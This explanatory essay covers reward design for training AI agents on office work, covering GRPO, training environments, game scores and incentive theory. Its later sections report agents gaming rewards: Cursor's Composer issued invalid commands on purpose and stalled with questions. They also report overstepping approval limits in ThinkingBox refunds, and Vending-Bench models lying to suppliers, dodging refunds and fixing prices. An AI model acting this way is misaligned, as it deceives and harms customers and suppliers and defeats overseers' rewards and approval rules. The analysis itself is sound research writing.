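# Reward functions for software agents: why business tasks are harder to score than games

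## How software agents are trained on rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a score, and a training procedure then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. For decades researchers applied the method mainly to games, robots and control problems. The current wave, which began in 2024 with OpenAI's o1 model, applies it to large language models. Mathematics and coding problems came first, because a program can check the answers. Office work has followed. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe it as a major area of growth.

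One training step can involve tens of thousands of attempts, far too many for people to score, so developers write a rule, called the reward function, that automatically computes a numerical score for each attempt. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on training a model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote that the reward decides the direction of training.

### An invoice to enter

A software agent is a program that carries out a task by operating other software. Today it is nearly always a language model connected to tools. It reads a request, runs a command or clicks the mouse, reads the result, and then takes the next action.

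Take an ordinary task from accounts payable, the part of a firm that pays its suppliers. A supplier has sent a PDF invoice for 12,400 dollars, and the agent must enter it in the firm's accounting software. The work is right when eight requirements hold:

1. The record names the right supplier.
2. It carries the right invoice number.
3. It carries the right invoice date.
4. It carries the right due date.
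5. It shows the right amount, 12,400 dollars.
6. The record has the PDF as an attachment.
7. The system holds no duplicate record of the same invoice.
8. A manager has approved the invoice, because the firm's rules demand approval for any sum above 10,000 dollars.

The example is invented but realistic. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists reading PDF invoices, spotting likely duplicates and validating invoices against business rules among the jobs it assigns to agents. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a harder task, in which the agent must match six supplier invoices line by line against purchase orders and delivery receipts, and post only those that agree. *TRACE* (2026) analyzes a case with a similar approval rule, in which an agent handled a 45,000-dollar invoice by following an outdated written procedure. The old procedure treated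 invoices under 50,000 dollars as routine, but current policy required the procurement department to review anything above 25,000 dollars. The agent also passed over a field in the supplier's record that flagged the need for review.

In reinforcement learning terms, the state of the invoice task is everything the task touches, as it stands at a given moment: the rows in the accounting database, the files and the messages already sent. The agent sees only the part of the state that a screen or a tool's reply shows. An action is one thing the agent does, such as a search, a click or a command that saves a record. An attempt, also called a "rollout" or "episode", is one complete run from the request until the agent stops. The final state is what the databases, files and accounts contain when it stops.

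The policy is the agent's tendency to choose one action over another, given what it has seen so far. In a language model, the policy is stored in the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Training changes the weights. Because the policy is probabilistic, the same agent may attach the PDF to an invoice in one attempt and omit it from the same invoice in another, and training depends on this variation.

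### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used training method. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO removes the need for this second model by having the agent attempt the same task several times and comparing each attempt's score with the group's average.

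Suppose the agent attempts the invoice task four times. The grader, meaning whatever produces the score, gives 1 to an attempt that meets all eight requirements and 0 to any other. (Reward this stingy goes by the name of sparse reward.) One attempt gets everything right. Another leaves out the PDF, another mistypes the amount, and the last never obtains the manager's approval. The scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. GRPO turns each score into an "advantage":

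advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average is 0.25, so the good attempt scored 0.75 above it and each bad one 0.25 below. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4, or about 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the good attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each bad one −0.58. The same calculation gives these results for other outcomes.

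| Scores of the four attempts | Average | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| all 1 or all 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

The procedure then changes the model's weights to make attempts that scored above the group average more likely and those below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) describes. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced, and a rare failure is strongly discouraged. To keep each update small, the procedure gives no further benefit for moving probabilities past a set limit and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

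In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. If the successful attempt included an unnecessary visit to the supplier list, training makes that visit more likely too. Training also discourages the seven correct parts of the attempt that lacked only the PDF, along with the omission. The habits that matter become distinguishable from the accidental ones only over many groups.

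A group in which every attempt scores the same contributes nothing to training, because each score equals the average and each advantage is therefore zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this formally, showing that the advantages in a group always sum to zero and that equal rewards yield a gradient (the direction and size of the weight change) of exactly zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true no matter how many of the attempts were wrong. For example, if four attempts all skip the manager and all score 0, the agent remains as likely to skip the manager as before.

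Developers try to avoid training on groups of attempts that all pass or all fail. The electronics company Xiaomi, in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), used 1,568 tasks per training step with 16 attempts at each, about 25,000 attempts in all, and filtered out every such group. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the agent already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At a pass rate of 2 percent, a group of 16 still has only about a 28 percent chance of containing at least one success.

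The formula has two further consequences for writing a reward function. First, only relative differences within a group matter, so scores of 10, 5, 5, 5 would produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. Second, the update uses only the scores, not the invoice, the PDF or the approval. If the grader overlooks the missing approval and gives that attempt a 1, the scores become 1, 0, 0, 1, and training encourages skipping the manager just as strongly as doing the job properly.

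Technical failures can mislead training in the same way. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes how the developer Sergio Paniego was training a model to paint watercolours with code when he found that timeouts and unavailable scorers were returning zero, the same score as a bad painting. He changed the code to return no score in those cases and left those attempts out of the group.

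### What a training environment contains

A half-trained agent cannot practise on a firm's real ledger, so developers build a training environment. For business software, the environment has four parts: a replica of the application, a starting state, a request in plain language, and a grader that scores what the agent did. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which turns ordinary programs into environments, defines a task in nearly the same way.

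Replicas vary in how faithful they are. Barber and Denain mention clones of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, and quote a researcher who complained that many website clones are too buggy to be useful. Most tasks to run in these clones cost between 200 and 2,000 dollars each. For *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi had AI agents write local imitations of business programs. These imitations reproduce the supported operations, the resulting changes in the data, and the error messages. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) instead ran a real program, the open-source business management package Odoo, with a fresh database for every task.

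For the invoice task, the starting state is a database with suppliers, past invoices and perhaps a few confusingly similar records. Every attempt has to begin from the same state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, an environment that covers hotel bookings, insurance claims and similar work. ThinkingBox resets the data for each attempt and isolates attempts from one another, since otherwise neither scores nor rewards are reliable. For example, if the record from one invoice attempt stayed in the database, the next agent to enter the invoice correctly would create a duplicate and fail the seventh requirement.

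The request that the agent reads may not include everything the agent needs to know. The 10,000-dollar rule, for example, might be in a policy document that the agent has to look up. In ThinkingBox, a second language model plays the customer and reveals certain facts only when the agent asks for them.

The last component is the grader. It can use checks (small programs that each test one condition on what the agent left behind), an AI judge (a language model that scores the attempt), or both. Xiaomi used code to grade database values and file formats, and language models to grade open-ended content. The business-automation company Zapier allowed only code-based grading in its benchmark, described in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), so that scores would be repeatable and would not depend on another model's opinion. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires any grader, at a minimum, to return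 0 for the untouched starting state and 1 for a reference state in which the task is complete. This catches a grader that rewards doing nothing or that nobody can satisfy. It does not test how the grader scores the other states an agent might produce, so *UI-Mate* adds a separate stage to test and repair graders.

### Reward, benchmark score and what the employer wants

Developers can also use the same environment to measure agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, and its score is not used to update their weights. Training and benchmarking may use the same grader. In ThinkingBox, developers can use the same verdict as a benchmark score or a training reward.

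Training tasks have to differ from the benchmark's tasks, because an agent trained on the benchmark's own tasks may have learned only those. *AssetForge* (2026), which generates training tasks for business agents, compared its training data with all 600 public tasks of AutomationBench and found no overlap. Shepard and Salimans go further and compute the official scores on tasks they keep private.

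*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports a Microsoft experiment in training an agent on rewards. In one of the 507 benchmark tasks, a traveller asks the agent to move a 1,450-dollar hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only once a manager has agreed. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B went ahead without asking the manager in 15 of its 20 attempts, refunding money and telling the traveller that the booking had changed. After 50 training steps on tasks outside the benchmark, the model left the booking and its payments alone in all 20 attempts. The number of benchmark tasks it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

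That is a real gain, though on about four tasks in five the model still failed at least once in 20 tries. ThinkingBox's own kind of check supplied both the reward and the score, so a flaw common to the training checks and the benchmark checks would not show up in either number. Outside tests offer some protection. Xiaomi, for example, measured its models on AutomationBench as well as on its own benchmarks.

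Developers sometimes knowingly use a reward that lowers benchmark scores. The model in *DeepSeek-R1* tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the result easier to read.

Users wanted readability, but the performance tests did not measure it. Employers also want many things that a reward does not measure, and an agent can earn full reward while neglecting them. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support environment at Uber AI Solutions in which the reward at first depended only on the outcome. In about 40 percent of the episodes that training reinforced, the agent had misrepresented a constraint. The paper does not report how many episodes that figure is based on, so it is better evidence that the problem exists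 than of how common it is. Rana and Ivanov observe that agents in practical use keep falling short of their benchmark results, and they attribute part of the gap to graders that do not match the task.

In the invoice example, the employer wants to pay the right company the amount owed, only once, and to have books that an auditor will accept. Someone translated those wishes into the eight requirements, which are facts that a program can look up. A forged invoice in a real supplier's name would meet all eight if it were entered correctly, had its PDF attached, and were approved by a manager who did not look closely.

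## What a game score supplies that business software does not

Someone had to write the eight requirements for the invoice. Researchers who trained agents on games seldom had to write anything like them, because the games already kept score. A game score is a number that a game computes from its own state, under rules that its designers settled before anyone played. Six properties make it convenient as a reward:

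- The game computes it, so nobody has to judge the play.
- The rules fix what earns points, and how many.
- It is a single number, which puts all attempts in order from worst to best.
- It often changes during play, so a good move soon shows.
- Nothing outside the game matters. A high score leaves no unpaid supplier behind.
- A reset is free, and every attempt can start from the same position.

Many games lack one or more of these properties. The best-known cases date mostly from 2012 to 2018. Their agents were small neural networks that began by pressing buttons roughly at random, whereas an office agent today starts from a language model that can already identify an invoice. The old cases are still useful because in each one researchers had to work without one or two of the properties but still had the rest.

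### Atari games and the size of a point

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connects learning programs to an emulator (a software imitation) of the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977. The agent receives the screen image and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward at each step is usually the change in the score since the previous frame, so if the score goes from 250 to 280, the reward is 30. The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of normal play. One command saves the complete state of the machine and another restores it. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory.

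For each game, somebody still has to find where the score is stored in memory and how to recognise that play has ended, as *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) points out. But they do this only once, and can then use the score for millions of attempts. The invoice requirements include a particular supplier, date and amount, so the next invoice needs new values.

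The difference in scale between games' scores was a harder problem. The highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind wanted one program, DQN, to learn all the games with the same training settings, but very large rewards can cause weight changes big enough to damage what a network has learned. So in their 2015 work they clipped the rewards, counting any gain of a point or more as +1 and any loss of a point or more as −1.

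Clipping rewards changes what the agent is trying to do. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but DQN counted it as 1, the same as any smaller reward. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explained in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the agent therefore learned to score often, not to seek larger rewards. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that clipping makes Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve, but works well overall because scoring often is a good way to score highly in many Atari games.

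GRPO would not need clipping for this purpose, since it already rescales the scores within each group. But rescaling does not determine how much different achievements are worth relative to each other. Ms. Pac-Man's designers decided how much a ghost is worth compared with everything else on the screen, and a researcher who clips the rewards overrides that decision. The accounting software has no rule for how many wrong due dates on an invoice are as bad as one missing approval.

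Some Atari scores also rewarded inactivity. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, Bellemare and colleagues found that an agent that took no action outscored trained agents because it lost no points. In Tennis, an agent could make the game last forever by not serving, so the environment lets researchers end an attempt after a set number of frames.

### Go and Montezuma's Revenge: late and rare rewards

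Go has an exact result only at the end of the game, and even that exactness depends on the choice of rules. When people finish a game, they agree on which of the stones still on the board are lost and remove them. A program needs another way to identify those dead stones. In a 2017 forum thread, *Good territory scoring rules for training computers*, a contributor called lightvector explained why, as far as he knew, every major attempt to train neural networks on Go had used area scoring. Under area scoring, a player counts both stones and surrounded points, so the program can play on until it has captured every dead stone without changing the result. Under territory scoring, the main alternative, those extra moves can reduce the player's score. The developers could choose a version of Go that a program could score, but an accounts department cannot choose its invoice rules for that reason.

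Go programs reached superhuman strength despite the late reward, in large part because they learned through self-play. When a program plays against itself, nearly every game has a winner and a loser, so even a weak program has a difference to learn from. An agent entering an invoice has no opponent, so all four of its attempts can fail, and under GRPO it then learns nothing from them.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, the rewards are too rare. To earn its first points, the agent must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, take a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to fetch a key. The chance of doing all this by luck is the product of the chances of each move, so if each succeeded one time in ten, the whole sequence would succeed one time in 100,000. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, put the rate for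 random play at about one reward every half a million steps. They also showed, on a simpler problem, that the time an ordinary learner needs grows exponentially with the number of correct moves required before the first reward.

One remedy was to add rewards that the game does not give. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), the agent received a bonus for reaching situations it had rarely seen. After 50 million frames, it had visited 15 rooms, while the same kind of agent without the bonus had visited two.

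Salimans and Chen kept the game's scoring unchanged and used the ability to reset the game to any saved point. They recorded one good game and started the agent right in front of the key, where a single jump earned the reward. Once at least 20 percent of attempts matched the recorded score from that point on, they moved the start a little earlier, and repeated this until the agent was playing from the beginning. It finished with 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording, after about 50 billion frames of training. The skill was somewhat brittle. When the researchers made the game randomly repeat a quarter of the agent's actions, its average score fell to 10,000.

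The method works only if it can restore any moment of the game exactly. Office agents may need something similar, because their successes can be rare for the same arithmetical reason. An agent that meets each of the eight invoice requirements half the time, independently of the others, succeeds completely once in 256 attempts on average. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) observed this rarity in flight bookings and email replies, where one mistake can ruin a whole sequence of actions.

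### CoastRunners: points without a race

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'.

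CoastRunners had counted the points correctly. Clark and Amodei had included the game in a benchmark for racing games on the assumption that its score reflected finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) later described the points as shaping, or extra reward for progress that should speed up learning, and noted that in this case they changed which strategy was best. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some Atari games, too, an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards and ignoring what people would call the main goal.

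Circling in the lagoon is excellent play if the only goal is points. It was a failure because the researchers wanted something the score did not measure. Employers are always in that position, because firms do not pay invoices to raise a score.

### The first web forms treated as games

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to apply the game approach to ordinary web pages. Its agents used low-level mouse and keyboard actions, as a game agent uses a joystick. The researchers saw two main challenges in collecting enough varied tasks and giving those tasks a well-defined reward.

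They met it by keeping the tasks small and closed. In the simplest ones, a short program drew a page about the size of an Atari screen and generated an instruction, such as which button to click. Because the program generated the instruction, it could also determine the right answer. For tasks on real websites, crowd workers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them, and the platform stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on a frozen copy. The page or the stored answer contained everything needed to judge success, nothing changed while the agent worked, and reloading the page reset the task completely.

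Later environments used larger sites. WebArena, on which *WebAgent-R1* (2025) trained its agents, has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and other sites. Such tasks can usually be completed in several ways, so a script checks only whether the agent reached the goal, which someone had to write down for every task.

### An expense claim in OSWorld 2.0

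*OSWORLD 2.0*, a benchmark that XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, is much closer to real office work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. The agent uses a real desktop with ordinary programs and 31 imitation web services, such as email, banking and team chat. New messages can arrive while it works, and in some tasks it can ask a simulated user questions, as in ThinkingBox.

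In one task, a researcher wants to claim back the cost of attending NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and of giving a talk at Stanford. The paper follows one attempt through 493 steps in five applications. The attempt starts with a tutorial already open on the screen, the employer's reimbursement guideline. By step 9 the agent has found the account codes it will need, such as 10120 for conference airfare. This part of the task most resembles a game because it has a rulebook, but the rulebook is written for people, and the benchmark's developers still had to turn it into checks.

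The agent then has to copy amounts from the receipts. The one for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 for service and $247.38 for taxes, followed by the total of $2,353.99. Only the total belongs in the claim. If the agent copied the room charge by mistake, no counter would drop, because the benchmark scores only the final state, hundreds of steps later. The claim also needs an employee number, which is not in the request or the emails. The agent finds it at step 139, in an old expense report.

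The task can also change along the way. A new email changes what the claim should contain, and the agent has to revisit its earlier decisions. In a purchasing task from the same benchmark, a manager raises the hardware limit from 1,000 to 2,000 dollars partway through and switches the approved supplier, so an order form that was right under the first instructions becomes wrong. Unlike a Go player, whose rules stay fixed throughout a game, the agent has to notice that its instructions have changed.

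At one point the supporting documents for the claim conflict, and the agent is supposed to ask the user before it submits anything. It can't find the answer by searching the software, because the user has that information. A visa application in OSWorld 2.0 is similar. The applicant's bank certificate shows 12,000 dollars where the programme requires 18,000, and one agent rightly stopped to ask for a new certificate. To score tasks like these automatically, the developers had to decide beforehand what the user knows and which outcome is then correct.

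At step 492 the agent submitted the claim, and the expense system accepted it and issued report number ER-2026-0530-001, even though the claim had errors in the location for the daily allowance and its attachments lacked a few images. The software records that a claim exists and who is to approve it, but it doesn't measure the claim's quality. The score of 0.76 out of 1 came from checkpoints that the benchmark's developers wrote, averaging about 27 per task. The developers also had to decide how much weight to give each checkpoint.

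Unlike a game, the claim also affects the outside world. It moves money, and an approver or an auditor may rely on it later. Another task in the benchmark shows that an agent can score well while causing harm outside the task. The agent earned full marks for completing a machine-learning project and publishing the code, but the code contained a fake secret access key that the developers had planted. A separate safety check caught this, and the score for the task did not change.

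The benchmark can restart the expense claim only because its developers run their own copies of all the services involved. AI Engineer's *RL environments & simulators*, a guide for developers, says that resetting such software may involve files, databases, running processes, queues, clocks and caches. A background process that survives the reset can then change the restored files. Restoring the local data also does not undo anything that has already left the system, such as a payment or an email to a customer.

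### Games, programming and business tasks compared

Programming falls between games and office work in how hard it is to score. AI Engineer gives the example of repairing a program's export of tables to CSV, a plain-text format that separates values with commas. The repair must keep the columns in order, handle values that contain commas, and not change how other programs call the function. A developer can write tests for all three requirements, and the agent can usually run its own tests as it works. A test that checked only for an output file would reward the agent for producing any file, even if the repair met none of these requirements.

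| Property | Games | Programming with tests | Business tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software computes the score | Usually | Yes, once someone has written the tests | Rarely; someone writes checks for each task |
| The rules fix what counts | Yes | For whatever the tests cover | In part; policies, new messages and the user's answers also count |
| It is a single number | Yes | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed | Several requirements with no agreed weights |
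| It changes during the work | Often in Atari games; only at the end in Go | Whenever the agent runs the tests | Seldom before the end |
| Nothing outside matters | Yes, if points are all that anyone wants | In part; security and readability matter too | No |
| A reset is free | Yes | Nearly, in an isolated copy | Only in a replica that someone has built |

The columns describe typical cases. Many games would not fit the first column well, and *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* noted in 2014 that newer console games had moved away from scores. Business tasks can often be checked automatically once someone has written the checks. Even in OSWorld 2.0, code determines about 88 percent of the total score, and language models judge the rest.

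A few business tasks come with something much like a game score. In a bank reconciliation, a bookkeeper matches a firm's ledger against its bank statement, and the accounting software computes the remaining difference. That number shrinks as the work proceeds and reaches zero when the job is done. But an agent could also get it to zero by posting a made-up adjustment for the missing amount, much as the boat in CoastRunners collected points without finishing the race.

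## Profit, ticket counts and user reactions as scores

Business software rarely scores a task, but firms do track business metrics, such as profit, the number of tickets (customer requests) a help desk has closed, and which suggestions a software company's users accept. If one of these metrics could serve as the reward, nobody would have to write eight requirements for an invoice.

Profit fails as a score for the invoice task. Suppose the 12,400 dollars are for office cleaning. An agent that enters the invoice adds an expense to the ledger, which lowers the month's reported profit by 12,400 dollars. An agent that leaves the PDF in the inbox keeps reported profit high until the cleaning firm complains. If three attempts out of four enter the invoice correctly and the fourth ignores it, GRPO reinforces the fourth and discourages the other three. A manager can safely read the same figure in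 a monthly report because they can ask whether any bills are missing, but training uses only the number.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave this problem its best-known name in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his cases was an insurance company that hoped its staff would pay medical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, and it also tracked how many claims staff paid within two days. Customers complained when they received too little but usually not when they received too much. Sometimes a doctor's statement left it unclear which of two operations a patient had had. Writing to ask would have broken the two-day standard, and new employees soon learned to pay when in doubt.

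The number of complaints is a fair sign of mistakes as long as nobody is trying to reduce it. Staff who want to reduce it can do so by paying the correct amount or, more quickly, by overpaying.

Boettger and Greer (1994) defended such rewards in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that it can then make sense to reward one and hope for the other. An insurer, for example, wants both speed and accuracy. But the unrewarded goal then needs some other support, such as professional pride or a watchful supervisor. A language model may have careful habits from its earlier training, but if careless attempts keep scoring higher, each update weakens those habits.

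### Effort on the task nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models the problem mathematically. An employer pays a worker a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on a measured result. The worker has several tasks and puts effort into each until a little more would not be worth it to them. A task that nobody can measure brings no bonus, so it gets only the effort the worker would give it without one.

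A small invented example shows the mechanism. A help-desk worker has eight hours a day to divide between closing tickets, which the firm counts, and making sure that the customers' problems have really gone away, which it does not. Left alone, the worker prefers an even split. If *c* is the number of hours spent closing tickets and *b* is the bonus for each of those hours, the worker chooses *c* to maximise

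payoff = *b* × *c* − ½(*c* − 4)²

The first term is the bonus and the second is the worker's dislike of an uneven day. The payoff is highest at *c* = 4 + *b*, so each extra unit of bonus moves one hour from the uncounted task to the counted one. We also assume that the worker closes four tickets an hour, and that the firm's benefit is the product of the hours spent on each task, because the firm needs both.

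| Bonus | Hours closing tickets | Hours making sure | Tickets closed | Benefit to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The ticket count doubles while the benefit falls to nothing. A manager who looked only at the count would see steady improvement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a more extreme case, in which the worker cares only about the total effort and not how it is divided between tasks. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then draws all the effort to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They suggest that this is why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A builder in a hurry would save time on the details, which a homeowner finds hard to measure.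 They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test in order to look like a better teacher.

A developer cannot copy the fixed wage, because an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from equal rewards. Other remedies in the model carry over better. An employer can restrict what the worker may do, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could likewise train an agent only to enter invoices and leave detecting forgeries to someone else.

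In this model, one metric is enough when work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, because the bonus then improves both. For example, an agent that reads an invoice closely to copy the amount is probably also more likely to notice a forgery.

Unlike the workers in this model, language models do not tire or need compensation for hard work, but they do have to divide up a limited number of steps and tokens. Some ways of raising a metric, such as lying to a supplier, also take hardly any effort.

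### A vending machine run for profit

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, built a benchmark that scores agents only on money. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, paying daily fees and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. It starts with 500 dollars, and its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, the Japanese news site TechFeed reports. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

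Andon Labs uses the balance only to compare models, but the results also matter for training, because a reward based on the balance would reinforce whatever raises it.

Balances rose quickly during 2026. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500, according to Futurism. In July, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, the highest on the leaderboard at the time, according to TechFeed.

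Several models lied to suppliers. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40 percent price cut. It had in fact bought from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier, according to the website Claude World. Claude Fable 5 invented a rival distributor with a lower quote, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes.

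Customers lost money when the models avoided paying refunds. At the end of its year, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and noted that it had saved hundreds of dollars. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena runs. In one run, the model reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

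Price-fixing was the most common offence among rivals. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 accepted a price agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. In a different set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also planned to turn one competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. Opus 5 joined price agreements and broke them. It broke 11 truces across all its runs, while OpenAI's GPT model broke two and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one.

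It is less clear that any of this bad behavior raised profits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid 655 dollars in refunds and still won the Arena, finishing with about 7,400 dollars to Opus 5's 7,000. If the 655 dollars covered the same six runs, refunds cost it about 110 dollars a run. Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and lost to it in the Arena. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned much less, but largely because it ran its business badly. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, and often left its machine mostly empty.

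So the final balance doesn't show whether an agent behaved honestly. But if two runs are otherwise alike, the one that withholds a refund ends with more money, and training on the balance would favour it. A real firm that ignored refunds could lose customers or face a regulator. A developer who wanted simulated profit to reflect those consequences would have to program each of them, which again means specifying by hand what the score should count.

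The agents were told to make more money than the others, so some of this conduct was, in a sense, obedient. They also often knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone would detect an act than on how much harm it would do.

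### Training on users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has gone further than benchmarking and trained models on a live metric. Its first such system, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

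0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent. The model therefore learns to stay silent when it is less sure than that. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. On equal traffic, that works out at about 1 percent more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with far fewer interruptions.

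User reactions work well as a metric for Tab because the user responds immediately to one small suggestion and can see most of what matters.

In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that each round of training takes about five hours. It collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before release. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. These gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error.

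Composer also learned two ways around the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent had issued an invalid command to a tool. The agent began to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. For example, if success earns +1 and failure −1, a task with a 30 percent chance of success is worth −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

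Leaving out attempts when the scorer failed was right in Sergio Paniego's watercolour project, because the agent did not cause those failures. Composer, however, could cause its own attempts to be left out.

The second trick was harder to tell from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and there was no penalty for code it had not written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask some of these questions, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of interactions with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

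In office work, a user may also react favourably for the wrong reason. In the ThinkingBox experiment, for example, the traveller who received an unapproved refund would have had no cause to complain, but the manager whom the agent never asked would have objected.

### Delay, noise and small contributions

Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Many results of office work take much longer. A company may notice a duplicate invoice only when the supplier returns the second payment, or at the yearly audit. If a model changes every five hours and the outcome of its work arrives after thirty days, that outcome comes from a version 144 updates old. The training methods described here work best on attempts by the current version, and Jackson and colleagues warn that older data make training harder and more likely to go wrong. They expect feedback to become rarer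 as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

A simulation can shorten the wait for results, as Vending-Bench does by covering a year in one run. But thousands of messages then share a single score. If the year is profitable, basic GRPO would reinforce even a foolish order that happened to do no damage.

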